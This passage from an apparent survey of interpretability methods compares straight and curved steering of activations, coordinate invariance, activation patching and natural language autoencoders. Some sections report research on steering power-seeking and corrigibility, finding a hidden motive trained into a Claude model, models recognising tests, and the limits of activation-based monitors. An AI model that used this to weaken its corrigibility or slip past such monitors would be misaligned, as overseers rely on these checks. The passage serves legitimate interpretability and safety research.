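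The circle of weekdays shows what curvature does. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), so the vector from Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding half of it to Monday gives

(1, 0) + 0.5 × (−1.90, 0.43) = (0.05, 0.22).

This point is only 0.22 from the centre, whereas every day is at a distance of 1. Its direction is still sensible, since 77 degrees is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday. If later layers use only the angle, the straight path passes through the four days in the right order, though Tuesday and Wednesday take up only the middle 29 per cent of it. If later layers score each day by its inner product with the activation, the scores at the midpoint are 0.20 for Tuesday and Wednesday and 0.05 for Monday and Thursday. The output would then be uncertain, but Tuesday and Wednesday would still be the most likely days.

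The full vector moves Monday exactly to Thursday, but as with the seasons earlier, it doesn't move the other days forward by the same amount. The table shows where each day ends up.

| Starting day | Three days later | Nearest day after adding the vector | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Thursday | Thursday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday | Friday | Thursday | 1.76 |
| Wednesday | Saturday | Thursday | 2.55 |
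| Thursday | Sunday | Thursday | 2.93 |
| Friday | Monday | Thursday and Friday equally | 2.80 |
| Saturday | Tuesday | Friday | 2.19 |
| Sunday | Wednesday | Friday | 1.32 |

A rotation by 154 degrees would move every day forward by three. Rotation is a linear map, so linear methods can still shift this feature, even though adding a fixed vector cannot. To always produce Thursday, a researcher can replace the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the circle with Thursday's vector, much as Engels and colleagues did.

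### Steering along a fitted curve

Sarfati and colleagues compared steering along straight and curved paths between last-layer activations. They started from activations for a mean of 300 and steered towards those for 700, aiming for a mean of 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering along the straight line brought the mean of the model's predictions to 500 but made them much more spread out. When they steered along a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for intermediate means, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

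The straight path did not have to fail here. Apart from a final rescaling, the halfway activation gives each number the average of its scores at the two ends. If both ends were exact normal distributions, averaging the logarithms of their probabilities for a number y would give, up to a constant,

−½ × [(y − 300)² + (y − 700)²] / (2 × 100²) = −(y − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2.

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation of 100. A model could therefore represent these distributions along a straight line, and the extra spread comes from Llama's activations departing from this ideal. This may be because Llama gives very unlikely numbers more probability than a normal distribution would.

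Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activation for a new combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate shifts for each. The predictions were poor, so a path that works for changing the mean at one standard deviation may not work at another.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, by Wurgaft and colleagues, compares steering along straight and curved paths for days, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". At layer 28, the researchers averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along this curve, or along the straight line between two averages.

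The model's answer moved through neighbouring days in order along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. To score the paths, the researchers fitted another curve through the average output probabilities for each answer. They measured the distance between an output p and a point q on this curve as −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is 0 when p and q are identical. The table gives the total distance from the output curve along each path.

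| Concept | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The jumps fit an arrangement in which each day has its own direction as well as a position on a circle. A flat circle alone would not produce them, because the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would be closer to Tuesday and Wednesday than to either endpoint. If the seven days were instead perpendicular vectors of length 1, that midpoint would have an inner product of 0.5 with Monday and Thursday and 0 with every other day, so the answer would switch directly from one to the other. The curved path avoids this because it runs through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, which should make the model give those answers wherever the averages lie. An orderly sequence of answers is therefore weak evidence that the model uses a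 continuous curve.

The scoring also favours the curved path because it treats an even split between Monday and Thursday as unnatural, although that split would be the right answer to some ambiguous questions.

Wurgaft and colleagues' reverse experiment is a stronger test. They chose a path along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether these lay near the activation curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. They measured the match only in the directions in which the curve varies, so the activations could have differed from it in other directions.

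The straight and curved paths end at the same activation, so a researcher who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday, and knows that the activation starts at Monday, gains nothing from following the curve. The curve helps when the researcher wants to stop at a value in between, and probably helps more over long distances. In text-to-image models, *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the path for hair curliness was less straight over wider ranges, with a nonlinear share of 25 per cent over the full range.

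### Rudeness, power-seeking and other traits

Most traits that researchers want to steer have no known order, unlike days and ages. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such traits in two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The method compares an activation with stored training activations, using squares or cubes of inner products, and summarises the results in 20 new coordinates. It takes a straight step in these coordinates and converts the result back, which gives a curved path in activation space. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the 20 coordinates missed.

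For the first four traits in the table, the models answered multiple-choice questions, and the figures show how many percentage points steering added to the probability of the answer matching the trait. For the other four, the models wrote freely and another language model scored the text out of 100. The figures show how much steering raised that score. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown.

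| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, straight | Phi, curved | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

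Curved steering beat straight steering in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons. In the eight free-writing comparisons, it won three, lost four and tied one. The multiple-choice results for Phi are suspicious. Straight steering changed Phi's choices by less than 3 points on every trait but raised its free-writing scores by 61 to 90 points. Straight steering can clearly affect the model, so it may have done badly on multiple-choice questions because of the layer or strengths the researchers used.

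The gains may come from differences in step length rather than from curvature, because the curved method takes steps of different lengths from different activations. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking in Llama, the steps tended to be longer when the activation was farther from its target, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, where straight steering worked better, and close to zero for humour, excitement and sadness. A straight vector whose length varied in the same way might achieve some of the same gains, but the comparison did not include one.

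The case for curved steering is therefore strongest for intermediate values of ordered and cyclic concepts. For ordinary traits, the results are mixed and come from two small models. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested, and note that it is unclear whether a single curve is the right object to fit for such concepts.

### The cost in data and computation

Raval and colleagues generated between 5,682 and 9,778 labelled examples for each trait. An ordinary steering vector needs far fewer. For most of the 36 behaviours that Braun studied, a vector computed from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one computed from 500 pairs.

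The curved method also must compare each new activation with the stored ones. With 2,000 stored activations of 2,048 coordinates each, this takes about 4 million multiplications per token, whereas adding a vector takes 2,048 additions. The extra work is small beside the roughly one billion multiplications that a model of this size performs for each token, so the need for labelled data is the bigger drawback.

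Wurgaft and colleagues' method needs a different kind of label. The researcher must know which value each activation represents and how the values are ordered. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes this requirement by learning the surface from unlabelled activations, but it still evaluates the resulting paths against Wurgaft and colleagues' output curve, which requires labels.

### When steering has the opposite effect

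Braun measured how often ordinary steering fails on 36 behaviours, taken from multiple-choice tests of traits such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each behaviour, Braun computed a vector from 250 pairs of activations and applied it to 500 new questions. Steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across behaviours.

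Steering worked better when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the steering vector. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, so rewording them did not solve the problem. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

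However, the differences can scatter even when the feature is straight, because the two activations in a pair may also differ in the answer they contain, such as A or B. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) to every difference, and the letter contributes (0, 3) or (0, −3), depending on which answer matches the behaviour. The differences are then (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which is exactly the direction of the behaviour, but each difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with it.

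The strength of steering also varied between behaviours, because Braun added each vector at its own length. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. The weaker steering of the least steerable behaviours could explain why the effects were small, but not why so many had the wrong sign.

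The later layers can reverse the effect of steering even when the feature is a straight line. For a step of size s in a fixed direction, the change in the desired behaviour is approximately gs + ½cs², where g is the initial slope and c is the curvature of the model's response. If g is 1 and c is −4, a step of 0.1 increases the behaviour by 0.08, but a step of 1 in the same direction decreases it by 1.

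Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of curvature in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, using the second derivatives of a loss for the target behaviour. Steering along the directions of sharpest curvature reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 per cent of cases. When they removed these directions from ordinary steering vectors, the vectors hardly changed (their cosine with the originals was above 0.974), but the curvature along them typically fell to a quarter of its original value. A sharply curved response to a straight feature can also make steering unreliable, so unreliable steering alone does not show that a feature is curved.

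### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector that works is not necessarily the direction the model uses. For small steps, adding v to the activations changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's slopes with respect to the activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) points out that if Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect. For example, if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) are equivalent, although they are 79 degrees apart. J changes with the prompt, so v and v + v₀ are equivalent on every prompt only if Jv₀ = 0 on every prompt.

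To test this, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including formality and politeness. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Such small changes would be likely even if only one direction mattered, because a random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction and so would hardly affect the one that mattered.

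They also compared each steering vector with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either one gave trait scores within 0.25 standard deviations of each other. The similar scores in all ten comparisons suggest that both vectors had weak effects, rather than that they worked equally well. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so if the components had strong effects, about half of them should have pushed the trait the wrong way.

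Braun's comparison of training prompts is better evidence, because every type of prompt produced vectors that raised the score of the desired answer on average. For the same behaviour, vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07 but performed about equally well overall. They were not interchangeable, however, because they did not always work on the same questions.

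A low cosine similarity between two steering vectors is poor evidence that they affect different concepts. A comparison of their effects should also control for length, since a longer vector may have a larger effect just because of its length. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) controls for length when comparing vectors that control which language a model writes in.

### Whether steered activations leave the manifold

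Sarfati et al. and Wurgaft et al. attribute the failures of straight steering to activations leaving the manifold. In both studies, the manifold is a curve through the average activations for one feature. A point off this curve may still lie well within the cloud of all activations the model produces.

There is some evidence that ordinary text can also take activations off the curve. In the *Spokes, not a Ring* experiments, a phrase that left the day uncertain moved the activation inside the circle of weekdays. Sarfati and colleagues gave their model lists whose mean changed suddenly from 300 to 700. The model's predictions spread out more after the change and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The broad predictions that straight steering produces may therefore resemble the model's normal response to conflicting evidence.

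Raval and colleagues tried to measure curvature directly. They trained small networks to describe activations with a few coordinates, then divided the distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their coordinates. They interpreted ratios well above 1 as evidence against a flat geometry. But because they used the straight-line distance between coordinates instead of activations, the ratio also depends on the scale of the coordinates. If a network described a perfectly flat sheet at half its actual size, every ratio would be 2.

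To show that steered activations are abnormal, researchers would have to compare them with a large and varied sample of ordinary activations. If steering fails because it moves activations outside the region that ordinary activations occupy, it should fail most often when the steered activation is farthest from any ordinary one.

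## Comparing, patching and translating activations

The measured distance between a steered activation and ordinary ones depends on the choice of coordinates. So do cosines and principal components, which supply much of the evidence in earlier sections. Yao and colleagues ask which quantities stay the same when one rewrites a model in different coordinates without changing its outputs. A quantity that changes describes one set of weights, not the function the model computes.

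### Which measurements survive a change of coordinates

The table shows how much activations can be changed without altering common quantities. Quantities in the upper rows are also unaffected by the more limited changes in the rows below them. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) measure how similar two networks' activations are.

| Change of coordinates | Quantities that survive it |
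|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Number of dimensions the activations span, dimension of the overlap between subspaces, CCA |
| Rotation and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Cosines between directions, leading principal components, dimension estimates from neighbours, CKA |
| Rotation, plus a shift | Distances, size of a steering vector, reconstruction error of an autoencoder |

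The coordinate changes that leave a model's behavior the same depend on where in the model researchers read the activations. In attention, the model computes a query vector and a key vector at each position. The inner product of a query with an earlier key is the attention score, which determines how strongly the model attends to the earlier position. Suppose two keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a query is (3, 1). The keys are perpendicular, and their scores are 4 and 2. Multiplying the first coordinate of every key by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every query by 3 turns the keys into (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the query into (1, 1). The scores are still 4 and 2, so the model behaves identically, but the cosine between the keys has risen from 0 to 0.8.

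Many models encode positions by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys. In these models, the weights can compensate only for changes that rotate and scale each pair as a unit. Yao and colleagues prove that even these changes alter cosines.

This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to the cosines between them. It could discard different tokens in two versions of a model that have identical outputs. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other. For the single query above, this is (4 − 2)² = 4 in both versions. They dispute only that cosines between keys can explain why KeyDiff works.

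Changing the queries and keys does not change the residual stream, so it does not undermine cosines measured there. The weights can compensate for a rotation of the whole stream, but a rotation leaves angles unchanged. They generally cannot compensate for stretching a single coordinate, because this changes some activations' lengths more than others, which affects the rescaling before each attention or MLP step. Angles in the residual stream are therefore much less arbitrary than angles between keys. After the last rescaling step, the weights can compensate for stretching, which is why Park and colleagues could choose their own inner product for the final activations.

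Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, because it has one particular set of weights. But they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the same angles appear in separate training runs.

Requiring a similarity score to stay the same under every invertible linear map also causes problems when a layer has more coordinates than there are texts to compare. If researchers compare two networks on 1,000 texts using layers with 4,096 coordinates, an invertible linear map can generally turn one set of activations into the other exactly. Kornblith and colleagues showed that the score then cannot distinguish the networks.

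### Similarity scores and pictures

Superposition also makes networks harder to compare. Suppose two networks represent the same two features, but the features' directions have a cosine of 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in the other. Two texts that each contain a different one of these features will look similar in the first network and dissimilar in the second, although both networks represent the same features.

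*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) calculates the size of this effect for CKA and representational similarity analysis, which both compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and have independent random directions in each network, the expected score for m features in d dimensions is about d/(d + m). Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 dimensions would then score only about 0.09, where 1 means a perfect match.

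In simulations, networks that shared only some features could get higher similarity scores than networks that shared all of them but had fewer dimensions. The scores recovered when Liu and colleagues used autoencoders to extract the features before comparing them. Independent random feature directions are the worst case, since networks trained on similar data may arrange features in similar ways. Still, a low similarity score is poor evidence that two networks represent different things.

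Researchers often inspect activations with UMAP, a method that draws high-dimensional points in two or three dimensions. It links each point to its nearest neighbours, then arranges the points so that linked ones stay close together. The method's justification assumes that the points are spread evenly over a manifold, but it produces a picture for any cloud of points, so a smooth picture is not evidence of a smooth surface. UMAP would flatten the six wedges from the earlier example of sparse superposition into a plane, although they cannot fit there without tearing or overlapping. It also adjusts the scale of distances around each point, which hides differences in density.

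### Copying activations between texts

Activation patching assumes much less about geometry. For example, the text "Ana and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ana". If Ana is the giver instead, the text should continue with "Ben". A researcher runs the model on both texts and copies the activation at one layer and position from the second run into the first. If the model's answer changes from "Ana" to "Ben", the copied activation carries information that affects the answer.

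The model produced the copied activation on a real text, so patching does not require features to be straight or the cloud to be smooth. However, the activations around it come from a different text, and the combination may never occur naturally. Copying a whole activation also shows only where the model stores the information, not how.

To learn how the model stores information, researchers copy only part of an activation, which again requires geometric assumptions. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 when a feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0 in practice, but a nonzero value would change the output. Replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) has no effect. But copying only the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) gives (0, 1), which changes the output. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model uses the diagonal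 direction to represent the feature. Makelov and colleagues described this kind of "interpretability illusion" in 2024, though others have disputed some criticisms of this kind.

Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, looks for the part to copy. It starts from an algorithm that the network might be using. In one task, a network receives two pairs of vectors and must output yes if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm computes p (whether the first pair matches) and q (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether p and q are equal. If both pairs match, replacing p with its value from an input whose first pair does not match should change the answer from yes to no.

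To make the same replacement in the network, the method rotates an activation, copies some of the rotated coordinates from another run, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The score is the percentage of test cases in which they agree. The method can find a variable whose values lie on a circle, because it can copy a whole plane. But it assumes that each variable has its own flat subspace, perpendicular to those of the others.

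### When any function can serve as the map

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if an arbitrary invertible function replaces the rotation. They proved that one can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
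- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Sutter and colleagues show that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly meet the second condition if their numbers have unlimited precision. The third condition can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice.

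A small example shows why the test becomes empty. Suppose a network for the matching task gives these activations:

- p true, q true: (1, 0)
- p false, q false: (2, 0)
- p true, q false: (3, 0)
- p false, q true: (4, 0)

Later layers output yes if the first coordinate is below 2.5. This is always correct, but nothing suggests that the network keeps p and q as separate variables. A flexible enough map can still move the four points to the corners of a square, with p as one coordinate and q as the other. Copying p from the second case into the first then gives "p false, q true", which the inverse map turns into (4, 0). The network outputs no, as the algorithm requires. Every other replacement also works, so the score is 100 per cent, even though the map created the separation between p and q that the test was supposed to find in the network.

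A rotation cannot do this, because copying one rotated coordinate from (2, 0) into (1, 0) always gives a first coordinate between 1 and 2. The network therefore still outputs yes, and the test fails.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. In a small network trained on the matching task, rotations did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the network had combined p and q by then. Nonlinear maps were nearly perfect at every layer, so they gave no such indication of where the network stores its variables. Nonlinear maps also scored above 80 per cent on an untrained network, a case the theorem does not cover because an untrained network cannot perform the task.

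The results were similar for Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Ana and Ben. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights, whatever their size. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly before the first step and throughout training.

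One reply is that a good map should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, the scores were low. The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will generalise. But the nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test is not strict enough.

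Another reply is to keep the map linear. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps became nearly perfect only towards the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this intuitively favours linear representation, but that they cannot justify the intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also do part of the task. Restricting the map also assumes that the network represents variables linearly, which researchers may want to test. If a network stores a variable in an onion code, for instance, a failed linear search does not show that the variable is absent.

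Researchers had the same argument about probes, since a complex probe can learn a task instead of detecting what a network represents. They never settled how complex a probe should be, but their partial solutions also apply here. Researchers can report how the score changes as the map becomes more complex, or reject any kind of map that succeeds on an untrained network. The test becomes uninformative when the map can take almost any shape, but allowing curved features does not by itself cause this problem. The helix for numbers, for example, had fixed periods and failed when the researchers shuffled the numbers.

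### Translating activations into text

The natural language autoencoder, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in May 2026, translates activations into text without requiring researchers to choose a direction or subspace. It uses two modified copies of a language model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

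Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts using the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations, and in less than 3 per cent using other tools. The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognised 26 per cent of the problems in a coding benchmark as tests, and took less than 1 per cent of real conversations to be tests.

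In December 2026, Lindsey reported that translating activations into text was proving tractable, but that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, which is one sign of the shift to unwritten reasoning mentioned earlier.

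A description in words can refer to a point on a circle as easily as to a direction, so the method does not assume that every feature is a direction. But the training score, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) gives as the cosine between the original activation and the reconstruction, treats a small angle as a small difference in content. Suppose the original is (10, 1), the reconstruction is (10, −1), and the sign of the second coordinate shows whether the model considers a statement true. The cosine is 0.98, even though the description has reversed the model's judgment of the statement.

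Training to rebuild a single activation from a description also rewards guessing an average. Suppose one description fits (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). The best single guess for each is (0, 0), with the same error, so both descriptions get the same training score even though they narrow down the activation in different ways. If a feature's values lie on a circle, such an average can be far from all of them.

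Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training made descriptions of activations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour, but also led to more unsupported details. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In three model families, it kept the gain in usefulness and limited the increase in unsupported details.

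Even perfectly reconstructing an activation from its description would not prove that the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites early experiments by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. The paper also cites Anurin's finding that publicly released autoencoders mostly summarise the input and often invent quotations from it.

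False claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than invented quotations, which can be compared with the text. Anthropic therefore relies on recurring themes rather than single statements and tries to confirm them with other methods. Another limitation is that describing one activation takes hundreds of tokens.

Some uses of these tools depend on linearity more directly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to sums and differences of activations, as in the word analogies discussed earlier. The resulting descriptions mostly contained the analogy's answer and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. In another experiment, a model was trained to hide a secret word. Subtracting the original model's activations from the trained model's and describing the result revealed the word in most cases. These results are some evidence that the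 features involved add and subtract as the linear hypothesis predicts.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which reads out words associated with an activation, assumes that one linear map suffices for a whole layer. It measures how small changes in an activation affect later computation and averages the results over many token positions. A newer version, the J++ lens, groups activations into clusters, fits a separate map to each, and combines these into a single map, mostly by discarding the clusters that give poor results. Anthropic reports that this recovers intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The improvement suggests that a plain average over all of a layer's activations is a poor choice, but that one linear map can still recover useful information.

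### What each method assumes

The last column rates the evidence that each assumption holds in language models, which is a separate matter from whether the method is useful.

| Method | Assumption | What happens if it fails | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A flat boundary separates activations with and without the property | The feature may seem weak or absent | Strong for many individual features |
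| Steering vector | The same step has a similar effect from any starting point | Steering is weak or has the opposite effect | Mixed |
| Steering along a curve | Points between the averages are meaningful | Intermediate steps have no clear meaning | Moderate for ordered concepts, weak for other traits |
| Linear map for a relation | One linear map can replace several layers | The map gives wrong answers | Strong for many common facts, weak for rare ones |
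| Sparse autoencoder | Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions | Atoms split or merge features | Moderate, but weak that atoms are the model's own features |
| Autoencoder with blocks | Each feature fits in a small flat subspace | Blocks split or mix features | Moderate, from few language models |
| Regrouping atoms | Atoms of one feature have related patterns of activity | Groups combine separate features | Weak outside artificial data |
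| Fitting a circle, helix or other curve | The feature's values follow the chosen shape | The fit still returns a shape | Strong for numbers and character counts, weaker for weekdays |
| Estimating dimension from neighbours | Nearby points evenly cover a manifold | The number is not a true dimension | Weak |
| Testing embeddings for singularities | Token density is even and the balls are small enough | Smooth regions can look singular | Weak |
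| Cosines and principal components | Angles and relative lengths are meaningful | Results depend on arbitrary coordinates | Moderate in the residual stream, poor for queries and keys |
| Similarity scores | Networks with the same features arrange inputs alike | Identical features can give low scores | Weak under superposition |
| UMAP | Points evenly cover a manifold | The picture shows a surface anyway | Weak |
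| Activation patching | The copied activation makes sense in its new context | Effects may come from unnatural combinations | Moderate for closely matched texts |
| Distributed alignment search | Each variable has its own flat subspace | The search misses variables or finds false ones | Moderate for some variables |
| Nonlinear alignment | The variable has a shape that a restricted map can capture | An unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm | Depends on the restriction |
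| Natural language autoencoder | A small angle means a small difference in content | Descriptions can be wrong about important details | Weak |
| Jacobian lens | One linear map works across a layer | Some activations give misleading words | Moderate |
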